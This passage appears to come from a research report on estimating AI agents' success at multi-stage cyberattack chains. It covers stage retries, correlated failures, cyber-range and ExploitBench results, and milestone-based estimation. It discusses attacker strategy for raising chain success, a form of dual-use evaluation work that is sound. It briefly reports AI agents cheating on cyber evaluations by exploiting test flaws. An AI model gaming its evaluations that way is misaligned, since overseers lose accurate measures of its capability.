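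Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k from plain resampling understates what a persistent adversary can do. Plain resampling starts every try from the same instructions, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. In a hypothetical stage where each try has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next try's chance by two percentage points, that figure rises to 88%.

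The scores come from a 2024 model on fairly easy exercises, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Each exercise was also a separate task rather than a stage in a chain. The finding that a fixed number of identical tries does not cap the attacker's chances should carry over, but the gain may be smaller, because an agent that solves nearly everything on the first try has little room to improve.

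For stateful environments, pass@1 is probably too strict. A login page that locks an account after several failures still allows several attempts, and an agent can correct some mistakes within a single run. Wei and colleagues also point out that an attacker with one chance at the real target will try to improve the agent elsewhere first. In their experiments, further training and workflow changes could raise the single-try score, but they used more computing time than retrying. Longer tries also raised the score, but it stopped rising after about 40 rounds of interaction with the environment.

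A chain can contain both stages that can be retried and stages that can't. Suppose an attacker can retry four stages without limit on a private copy, but has only one attempt at the fifth, which succeeds 10% of the time. The chance of completing the chain can't exceed 10%, however large the budget. Full retention keeps the four completed stages, but the attacker still can't retry the fifth.

Failures that alert a defender also prevent later attempts. If the defender detects one failure in ten and permanently shuts the attacker out, an attacker with a 10% stage success rate passes a stage 53% of the time and all five stages 4% of the time. The figures are the same for the faulty verifier, where one failure in ten also permanently ends attempts at a stage. Simulated networks usually lack such defenders, so their results may not show this limit.

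### Handing one stage's result to the next

Even a real success may be useless for the next stage. Stage 1 might succeed in a way that leaves no path to stage 2, or two successes from different runs might depend on conditions that never existed at the same time. If the attacker notices the problem immediately, it only lowers the stage's effective success rate. For example, a stage that succeeds 10% of the time but gives a usable result in only half of those cases has an effective rate of 5%. If the attacker doesn't notice, the unusable result is a false acceptance, and more attempts at stage 2 won't help.

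The result of a stage can also expire. Suppose a chain has two stages, each with a 10% success rate, and the result of stage 1 stays valid for only five attempts at stage 2. The attacker finishes within those five attempts 41% of the time, and otherwise has to repeat stage 1. The chain takes 34 attempts on average, compared with 20 if the result never expired and 110 if it expired after one attempt, which is the same as full reset. A target can therefore remove much of the benefit of retries without detecting the attacker, by making results expire before the attacker can use them.

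Evaluators face a version of this problem when they test stages separately. They usually start the agent from a state they have prepared, such as a network where the earlier stages are already complete. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term *transport assumption* for the assumption that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states an agent reaches by itself. Evaluators can't check this assumption with the stage tests, because those tests never include the states an agent reaches by itself.

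The error could go in either direction. A prepared state may be tidier than one an agent has reached after many mistakes, which would make the test too easy. But an agent that has worked through the earlier stages may have picked up information that the prepared state leaves out, which would make the test too hard. In that case, a bound on the attacker's chances that looks safe could be too low.

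The assumption also has to hold after every possible history, not just on average, because an attacker who keeps several successful results from stage 1 can choose the one that makes stage 2 easiest. Suppose stage 2 succeeds 19% of the time after half of those results and 1% of the time after the rest. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can tell the two kinds of result apart can continue from the better kind and succeed 19% of the time.

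### Attempts that fail for the same reason

A success rate of 10% can mean that an attempt on any target has a one in ten chance of succeeding. It can also mean that attempts always succeed on one target in ten and never on the others, for example because only some targets contain the weakness that the agent knows how to exploit. A single attempt on a randomly chosen target has the same chance in both cases. With ten attempts on the same target, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time in the first case but still only 10% of the time in the second, because every retry repeats the outcome of the first attempt.

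For a whole chain, however, a shared cause can make success much more likely. If the same feature of the target decides all five stages, a single run succeeds 10% of the time, compared with one time in 100,000 if the stages were independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-stage version, in which a hidden factor is favourable with probability r, and every attempt succeeds if it is and fails otherwise. The average success rate is then r for each stage and also for the whole chain, rather than the r² that independent stages would give.

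The difference arises because the stage success rate counts only attempts made after the earlier stages have succeeded. Stage 2 is certain to succeed on any target where stage 1 has, so its rate is 100%. An evaluator who sets up stage 2 on randomly chosen targets would measure 10%, because the attacker would never have got past stage 1 on most of them.

Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. The table compares four ways to get an average success rate of 10%. In every row, the same targets are vulnerable at all five stages, and attempts on a given target are otherwise independent.

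| Share of targets that are vulnerable | Success rate per attempt on those targets | One stage, ten tries | Five stages, one run | Five stages, ten tries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 65% | 0.001% | 12% |
| Half | 20% | 45% | 0.016% | 28% |
| One in five | 50% | 20% | 0.6% | 20% |
| One in ten | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The more the outcome depends on the target, the less ten tries help at a single stage. The success rate for the whole chain, shown in the last column, first rises and then falls as this dependence grows. When half the targets are vulnerable, an attacker who retries stages completes the chain more than twice as often as when all targets are equally hard. This is because the higher success rate on vulnerable targets applies at all five stages, while the chance of meeting a target that can't be breached lowers the chain's success rate only once. An evaluator who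 assumes independence can overestimate how much retries help at each stage and still underestimate the danger of the whole chain.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular target can also switch to another one after a failure. In the last row, trying ten different targets once each gives a 65% chance of at least one complete attack. The shared cause limits retries against one target, so it protects a single organisation much better than it protects a large group.

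The agent can also be the shared cause of repeated failures. Wei and colleagues saw their agent issue the same command over and over without making progress, and longer tries did little to fix this. Training the model for ten passes on its own successful attempts improved its single-try score on the training tasks, but made its solutions less varied and lowered its score with many tries. An attacker who plans to retry may therefore prefer a less reliable agent whose attempts differ. Changing the instructions or switching to another model can also end a series of identical failures, but neither helps if the target has no weakness.

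### How success grows with more tries

Experiments show that a language model's chance of success varies widely between tasks. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 2024 model, on a set of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one try per fault and 56% with 250 tries. If each try had had a 15.9% chance of success on every fault, ten tries would have fixed 82% of them and 250 would have fixed practically all. The model must have had a good chance on some faults and almost none on others.

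Another of their results shows the same pattern at much lower success rates. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. That is more than 300 times as many, but if each try had had a 0.02% chance of success on every problem, the model would have solved about 86%. Eight Pythia models solved none of the same problems with 10,000 tries per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

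For most of the models and tasks, the growth followed a regular curve. If c is the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries, then approximately

c = exp(a k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the results. The share keeps rising over several orders of magnitude, but each further gain takes many more tries than the last. The fit was poor for some combinations, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematical proofs, so the curve is a rough description and not a law. It also says nothing certain about tries beyond those that the evaluator has made.

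In a later paper, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi tries to explain this slow growth by deriving a similar curve from a simple statistical model, and defines a loss that falls as a power of the number of tries. Differences between tasks' success rates are enough to produce such a pattern. If every task has a 50% chance of success per try, the share still unsolved halves with each try and is 0.1% after ten. If success rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average for one try is still 50%, but the share unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten.

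*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates these differences between tasks from the randomness in repeated runs of the same task. In its example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another, and three tries in four go to the harder task, so the average success rate is 35%. If that rate applied to both tasks, at least one of five tries at a task would succeed 88% of the time. The correct figure is 75%, because many of the retries go to a task on which the agent usually fails.

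They also show why more runs can't replace more tasks. If an evaluator tests M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

[τ² + v/N] / M

where τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks and v is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited runs, the evaluator would remain uncertain about tasks outside the test. This formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, and testing more tasks won't correct a selection that is unrepresentative.

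To tell whether retries help at an attack stage, the evaluator needs repeated tries on several targets, with separate results for each. Suppose an agent makes ten tries on each of ten targets and succeeds in ten of the 100. If the successes are spread over six or seven targets, retries are likely to help on most of them. If all ten come from the same target, retries have achieved nothing on the other nine. The pass@1 score is 10% in both cases, so only the results for each target show the difference. To find out whether one cause determines the results across the whole chain, the evaluator also has to follow the same targets through several stages.

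## What do simulated networks and real intrusions show?

AISI uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test agents on all the stages of an attack against one target. The scores already include part of the benefit of stage retries, because an agent that fails at a step can keep its position in the network and try again. But they don't measure what an attacker could achieve by combining successes from different runs.

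### How far agents get

AISI's 32-step attack, called The Last Ones, takes place on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network and must gain full control of it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes a second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

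Both ranges are easier than many real targets. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents face no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. A failed attempt therefore usually only uses up tokens, which places the ranges near full retention.

The table gives results on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The figures for the leading US models and for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from an assessment that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) conducted jointly with AISI and published in July.

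| Model | Runs that finished | Average steps, all runs | Average steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 | about 18 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | about 22 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, the early Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in ten runs. Its three finished runs account for 96 of these, leaving about 124 for the other seven. The bottom row assumes that the average of 28.5 is for the two models that finished 6 and 7 runs.

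The early Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, but its unfinished runs got only about two steps further. Most of the difference came from three runs that reached the end. Readers who saw only the averages would think the newer model usually got further, when it mainly finished more often.

Very different obstacles can also produce the same average. Suppose ten runs complete an average of 16 of 32 steps. If all ten stop after step 16, step 17 is the bottleneck and no run has passed it. If five runs finish and five fail at the first step, the agent can do all 32 steps, and an attacker who could make five attempts at the first step would complete the chain about 97% of the time.

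The early Mythos Preview never finished the Cooling Tower range. AISI points out that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Its score of zero was therefore not evidence that it would fail at attacking industrial equipment, the part that evaluators most wanted to test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

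Ten runs are too few to measure such improvements precisely. One version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones 3 times and the other 6 times, but if they had been equally good at it, a gap at least that large would still have appeared 37% of the time, given nine completions in total. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs in the results covered by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and 3 of 10 in AISI's later post. The highest figure is 8 of 10, for Claude Opus 5. It comes from onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*, which quotes AISI's findings from Anthropic's documentation of the model.

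### A harder network

By December 2026, the strongest models could finish a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company with valuable research. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route to compromise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

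AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, but stage retries have little left to add for this model on this network. They could matter much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its score of zero doesn't show whether it failed at one late stage or never got started.

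The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took about five hours and cost about $50. An evaluator who stopped every run at 50 million tokens would have recorded at least half of them as failures. The median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

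These long runs involved much trial and error. AISI's technical report describes models that formed hypotheses, tested them, repaired their own tools and combined what they had learned on different systems. This is a kind of recombination, but it happened within one run, where the agent remembered its earlier findings and the network stayed in the same state, so it is not evidence that an attacker could combine results from runs on separate copies of the network.

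Two features of the test also made the attack easier. The machines ran automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to incidents. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the chain was shorter than AISI had intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a view of what the models can do with better tools or larger budgets, but their success rate could be lower than 12 out of 12 against a network with active defenders and no configuration error.

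### Retries inside a run

AISI plots the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones against tokens spent. Because agents can retry failed steps within a run, the curve already includes part of the benefit of retrying stages. An analyst who treats each run as a series of single attempts and then calculates the effect of retrying each stage will count some retries twice.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AISI, 2026) compared how far five models got on The Last Ones as they used more tokens, with five runs per model. Three models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, seemed unable to get any further, while the later version of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

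The agents learned only whether they had completed the whole task, so they had to judge for themselves whether each stage had succeeded. In tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of outside feedback by telling models whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On TerminalBench, a test of computer work at the command line, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. An attacker who can reliably check whether each stage worked might therefore do better than an agent on the range, but these results don't show by how much.

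An attacker can also recover from failures that would ruin a single run. An agent may settle on a wrong idea about the network, damage something it needs later or use most of its tokens on an early step. An attacker who has saved an earlier position can hand it to a fresh agent with a full token budget, a different model or a person. AISI scores each run separately, so its results don't reflect any of these options.

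McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total number of tokens fixed and counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. They did this only for the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On the two that consist of questions, with no environment to preserve, using ten short runs raised the share of tasks solved by 19 and 28 percentage points. On the three where a model builds up its work in a persistent environment, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, and some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs.

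These results fit the idea that restarting is a disadvantage when progress is valuable, since each short run begins from nothing. But the experiment compared long runs with whole-run retries. No run continued from another run's partial result, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of recombination.

### Estimating stage rates from run records

The completion rate alone is very little help in predicting how much stage retries would help an attacker. Suppose an agent completes a 32-stage chain in 10% of runs, and an attacker can try each stage five times. If one stage causes all the failures, that stage succeeds 10% of the time, and the attacker completes the chain 41% of the time, no more often than with five whole runs. If all 32 stages are equally hard, each succeeds 93% of the time, and the attacker completes the chain more than 99.9% of the time.

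An evaluator can narrow this range by recording where each run stopped. In an invented example, ten runs of a three-stage chain give the following results.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The product of the three rates is 10%, which matches the one completion in ten runs. If successes fit together and attempts are independent, five tries per stage complete the chain with probability

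(1 − 0.2⁵) × (1 − 0.5⁵) × (1 − 0.75⁵) = 74%

Five whole runs succeed only 41% of the time.

The 74% depends mostly on stage 3, and the estimate for that stage comes from four runs. One success in four runs gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 81% for the true success rate. Even if the other two rates are exactly right, the chance of completing the chain with five tries per stage could be from 3% to 97%. The estimate for whole-run retries is hardly more precise, since one completion in ten runs gives an interval of 1% to 95% for the chance of at least one completion in five runs.

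More whole runs would help, but they are an inefficient way to study late stages. Only four runs in ten reach stage 3, so an evaluator needs about 75 runs to observe it 30 times. Starting some tests directly at stage 3 would be more efficient if the prepared starting position is realistic.

The rates in the table also include any retries within a run. For example, the 50% is the chance of passing stage 2 with the tokens a run had left when it reached that stage. "Five tries" in the calculation therefore means five agents that each start the stage with a similar number of tokens.

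When runs end because they run out of tokens, it makes more sense to count successes per token. Suppose the four runs that reached stage 3 spent 60, 20, 10 and 10 million tokens on it, and one of them passed, which is one success per 100 million tokens. If the chance of success per token is constant, an attacker who saves the position before stage 3 has a 63% chance of passing it with another 100 million tokens and a 95% chance with 300 million. A run that arrived with only 10 million tokens left had about a 10% chance, so its failure is weak evidence that the agent can't do the stage. This calculation overestimates the attacker's chances if the agent keeps repeating an approach that can't work.

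For The Last Ones, this analysis would need little more than the step at which each run stopped and the tokens spent on it. Seven of the early Mythos Preview's ten runs stopped before the end. If the steps have to be done in order, at most seven of the 32 steps can have stopped a run. Readers could tell from where the ten runs stopped whether the failures had a common bottleneck or were spread across the attack.

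In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, progressed about as quickly as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such progress curves can't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going. A fresh copy of the agent started at step 11 may do well if the problem is sustaining a long operation, but it will probably get stuck at the same place if the problem is skill.

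The distinction becomes more important as runs get cheaper. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, and 70 runs are of little use if they all fail at the same step because the model lacks the skill to complete it.

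A recorded success can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent passes a stage by exploiting a flaw in the test, the stage's estimated success rate goes up, but an attacker can't expect to find the same flaw in a real target. Evaluators therefore need to check how the agent passed a stage before using that stage's success rate to estimate the effect of retries.

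### Partial progress on ExploitBench

High scores on the early stages of an attack don't guarantee that a model can finish it, even when every partial success counts toward its score. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It measured progress on a 16-rung scale, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice, and checked each rung automatically.

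Within a run, a model keeps credit for a rung even if its later submissions no longer reach it. The main results combine the rungs from three runs, so a model could earn one rung in the first run and another in the third without ever producing a submission that reaches both. The scoring therefore combines parts of different attempts without testing whether they work together. The final rung is different because it requires a working attack.

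Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the assessment by AISI and CAISI, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it reached the final rung on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's entire score came from partial progress, so the 32% is not an estimate of how often it would produce a working attack. Zero successes on 41 tasks are still compatible with an average success rate of up to about 7% per task.

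Lee and Brumley's results show where the models they tested got stuck. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, for which a model reached each level in at least one of three runs.

| Level | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gains limited control | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gains wider control | 21 | 2 | 0 |
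| Runs code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the bottleneck was moving from limited to wider control. Lee and Brumley argue that the cause was a limit in the models' reasoning rather than the budget of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Their best evidence is that runs stalled with very different numbers of turns left. They also argue that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last, but this is hard to reconcile with their own averages, in which Mythos Preview needed 63 turns to reach the flawed code and 206 to gain wider control.

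The estimate that Mythos Preview has an essentially 100% chance of moving from limited to wider control counts only the 21 flaws where it gained wider control. Across all 35 flaws where it gained limited control, the share is 60%. A stage success rate has to include the cases where the agent reached the stage but never passed it.

In the paper's counts of individual runs, Mythos Preview gained limited control in 99 runs and wider control in 41 of those, a success rate of 41% for that stage. If this rate had applied equally to every flaw, three runs per flaw should have given the model wider control on nearly 80% of the 35 flaws. Repetition raised the actual figure only to 60%, which suggests that some flaws were much harder than others.

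Partial progress can increase while completions fall. In a separate test, Lee and Brumley's software prompted models during their runs, for example to submit whatever they had so far. With these prompts, Mythos Preview gained wider control on 27 flaws, up from 21, but reached the final rung on 16, down from 18. Both changes could be due to chance, but an evaluator who looked only at wider control would have reported an improvement.

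Newer models have probably moved the bottleneck again. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench. An attacker using a weaker model, such as Kimi K3, might pass its partial result to a stronger model or a skilled person, but neither the joint assessment nor Lee and Brumley's results measure how often that would work.

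### An attack on a real cloud system

AISI has also let agents attack a real system of its own. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its research platform. The copy contained no real data but had the same defences as the live version. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that such a researcher should not be able to see.

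One model used less than £150 in tokens to find a route to other users' data that required five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project, including several models and methods, cost less than £1,000 in tokens.

The exercise shows that a model can find and carry out a five-step chain on a realistic, monitored system at low cost. It is much weaker evidence about recombination, because AISI doesn't report how many tries failed at each step or whether the five steps came from one run or several. The £150 figure also excludes spending on models that found nothing comparable, so it isn't an average cost per success across all the models tried.

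AISI's comparison of methods offers some evidence about verifiers. When a model only read the platform's source code, it produced more reports that it rated "high" or "critical" than with any other method. Many of these problems were less serious than the model had claimed, or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers spent so much time sorting through them that this method required the most labour. An attacker building a chain from such reports would have to do the same sorting.

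The agent got more conclusive results when it could test its ideas on the running system, probably because the system's response showed whether an idea worked. In another part of the exercise, a security researcher approved each of the model's actions and followed up the most promising leads by hand while the model kept searching. This resembles recombination, since a person chose which partial results to pursue. But the autonomous agent also found the weakness behind the five-step route, so human selection was not essential.

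A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected its repeated attempts to use other credentials. Defenders who responded quickly could have stopped the attack at that point.

Short news reports about real attacks can't fill the remaining gaps. A Jakarta Post article mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but doesn't explain how the attackers got from one stage to the next. To find out whether they recombined partial successes, investigators would need logs of how often the attackers tried each stage, which earlier result each attempt started from and what people decided in between.

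## Can stage tests be multiplied into an estimate for the whole chain?

Multiplying the success rates of separately tested stages can give a good estimate of how often an agent completes a chain in one run, if the tests start from realistic states and the chain is the only route to the goal. If an attacker can retry stages, the product alone doesn't give the chance of success, which depends on the individual rates, the number of attempts and how much progress each failure destroys.

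For example, if four stages each succeed 10% of the time, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10,000. But an attacker who has 40 attempts in total, and keeps all completed stages after a failure, completes the chain 58% of the time.

### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *milestone method* for tasks that an agent almost never completes. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain how it works and test it. Evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. For each milestone, they start the agent in a state where the earlier ones are already complete and record how often it reaches the next. The chance of completing the task in one run is then

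P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

DeepMind took the starting state from a human-written solution to the earlier milestones, but it can also come from one of the agent's own successful tries.

Stage tests require far fewer attempts than whole runs do, because most whole runs end before the later stages. If a chain has four stages, each with a 10% success rate, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 whole runs will produce no completions, and only about one run will reach the last stage. An evaluator who instead tests each stage 100 times can expect about ten successes at each. Multiplying the four measured success rates then gives an estimate with a standard error of about 64% of the true completion rate. This is imprecise, but matching it would take about 24,000 whole runs. Those runs would include about 27,000 stage attempts, compared with 400 in the stage tests.

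Højmark and colleagues prove that the advantage is general. With N tests at each milestone, the product never has a larger variance than the completion rate from N whole runs. Their proof uses an approximation for the variance of a product, but the exact variance gives the same result. Let xᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1 for each milestone. As a share of the squared true probability, the variances are

Product of stage tests: (1 + x₁/N)(1 + x₂/N)…(1 + xₙ/N) − 1

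Whole runs: [(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₙ) − 1] / N

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same terms in both lines. The second line divides each term by N, and the first divides it by N or a higher power of N, so the first line can't be larger.

### An older method for rare events

Scientists have used the same idea, called *multilevel splitting*, since the 1950s to estimate the probability of rare events in simulations. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) describes the simplest case, estimating the chance that a random quantity exceeds a high threshold. The analyst sets several lower levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. The estimate's variance is smallest when these chances are all equal and there are as many levels as possible. For an event with a probability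 of one in a million, for example, the analyst could use six steps with a 10% chance each.

Nobody knows in advance where such levels are, so adaptive versions of the method choose them during the simulation. The formulas of Bréhier and colleagues imply that an adaptive version can estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10% with some 20,000 samples, while plain simulation would need about 100 million. An evaluator of attack chains has less freedom to choose where stages end, because each must end at a point where someone can judge success and save the state. If one stage is much harder than the rest and contains no such point, the evaluator still has to observe a rare success in that stage.

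The starting states also matter. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes how the method works for simulated communication networks. Whenever a simulation reaches a new level, the program saves a checkpoint with everything it needs to restart there. The next round starts from these checkpoints, so each kind of state appears about as often as it would among complete simulations that got that far. Subset simulation, a related method from reliability engineering, uses a different sampling technique to get these frequencies right.

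The milestone method has no such guarantee if a person writes the starting state. Even when evaluators save states from the agent's own successes, a hard early stage may leave them with only a few, which may not be typical.

### How accurate were the estimates?

Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone method with whole runs on ten harmless tasks involving puzzles, calculations and short programs. Each task had two to eight milestones. They tested either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on each task, with 100 whole runs and 100 tests at each milestone, starting later milestones from the model's own earlier successes.

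They scored the whole runs under two rules. The strict one required the model to submit the correct result for every milestone in the prescribed order, and the other counted only the final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Whole runs, order enforced | Whole runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
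| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

When the order was enforced, the whole-run rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the rate was above the interval on seven.

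Two of those seven misses, marathon pace and Collatz sequence, were by less than two percentage points, which is within the random error of 100 runs. But chance can't explain the gaps for the scavenger hunt or freon volume. When the milestone order was enforced, the whole-run rate was inside the interval on six of the seven tasks. The underestimates on those six tasks came from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order.

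Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method. They expect larger underestimates on complex tasks, such as fixing a large program, where a person could reasonably start with any of several problems. An attacker may also skip a stage that the evaluator thought necessary, as models did on AISI's Zero Energy range because of a configuration error. If an agent always fails stage 2 in separate tests, multiplying the stage results gives an estimate of zero for the whole chain, even if the agent often finds a way around stage 2.

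The exception was the agent script task, where the method's estimate was too low even with the order enforced. The whole-run rate was based on a single completion, so this may have been luck. If the true rate were 0.3%, the upper end of the estimate's interval, 100 runs would contain at least one completion 26% of the time.

The starting states may also have been the problem. Only seven of 100 tries passed the first milestone, and their solutions were a poor base for the second. When the team started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose about fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4.3%. One completion in 100 runs is too little evidence to tell which estimate is more accurate.

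### Prepared states and states the agent reached itself

Later studies have found that separate stage tests can overestimate or underestimate success in whole runs. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents did worse when they had to use their own earlier results. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 passed the statistical comparison stage when they started from prepared inputs, but no agent passed it in whole runs, where it depended on the results of all the earlier stages. Multiplying the separate rates would have overstated the agents' capability.

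*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the opposite on long sequences of requests to other software. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them separately, which predicts a 35% success rate for a chain of 20. It completed 72.7% of such chains. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which counted only a chain's final result and the earlier checks that this result depended on, so a model could miss other intermediate checks and still pass. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to genuine competence at longer tasks.

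The error also didn't show up on short chains, so an evaluator who checked the product only on those would have trusted it too much. Across the models and environments in the main comparison, the predicted and actual success rates for two-segment chains were almost identical, partly because errors in different environments cancelled out. At 20 segments, the models succeeded 74.4% of the time, against a prediction of 41.4%.

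Separately tested stages of an attack chain may also not fit together. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build simulated networks from known vulnerabilities that the agents had already exploited one at a time. They first rejected 92% of the proposed three-stage combinations, for example because one stage would not give the attacker the access needed for the next. That left 1,840 candidate networks. An agent with a working procedure for every stage then completed the whole attack on 62.4% of these networks.

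More than a third of the candidates therefore failed, even though each stage had worked by itself and the stages matched on paper. Some may have failed because the agent was limited to 300 turns and one hour, rather than because the stages didn't fit together. Either way, succeeding at each stage separately was not enough to show that the agent could complete the chain.

Jiang and colleagues also tested agents on the remaining networks. Among runs that passed the first stage, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the attack. The agents started the rest of the attack from states they had reached themselves, so an evaluator can multiply the first-stage success rate by the share of those runs that finished, without assuming anything about prepared states. But the figures combine the later stages and include any retries within a run, so they don't give the success rate of a single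 attempt at each stage.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) distinguishes two calculations. A *product baseline* multiplies success rates measured at successive points on one compatible path. An *oracle-scaffolded baseline* multiplies success rates from separately chosen, clean starting states, which may never occur together in a real run. The second calculation needs extra assumptions about compatibility and independence. The paper recommends calculating the prediction before testing whole runs and using it as a baseline for comparison. If the measured success rate for whole runs differs from the prediction, at least one assumption is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which one.

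### Estimating success with an expert's help

If an agent never passes one of the stages, the simple product is zero, however often it passes the others. For such cases, DeepMind proposed a second method, *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the model generates N possible continuations, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the agent has received.

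If the expert picks option i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

1 / [i(i + 1)]

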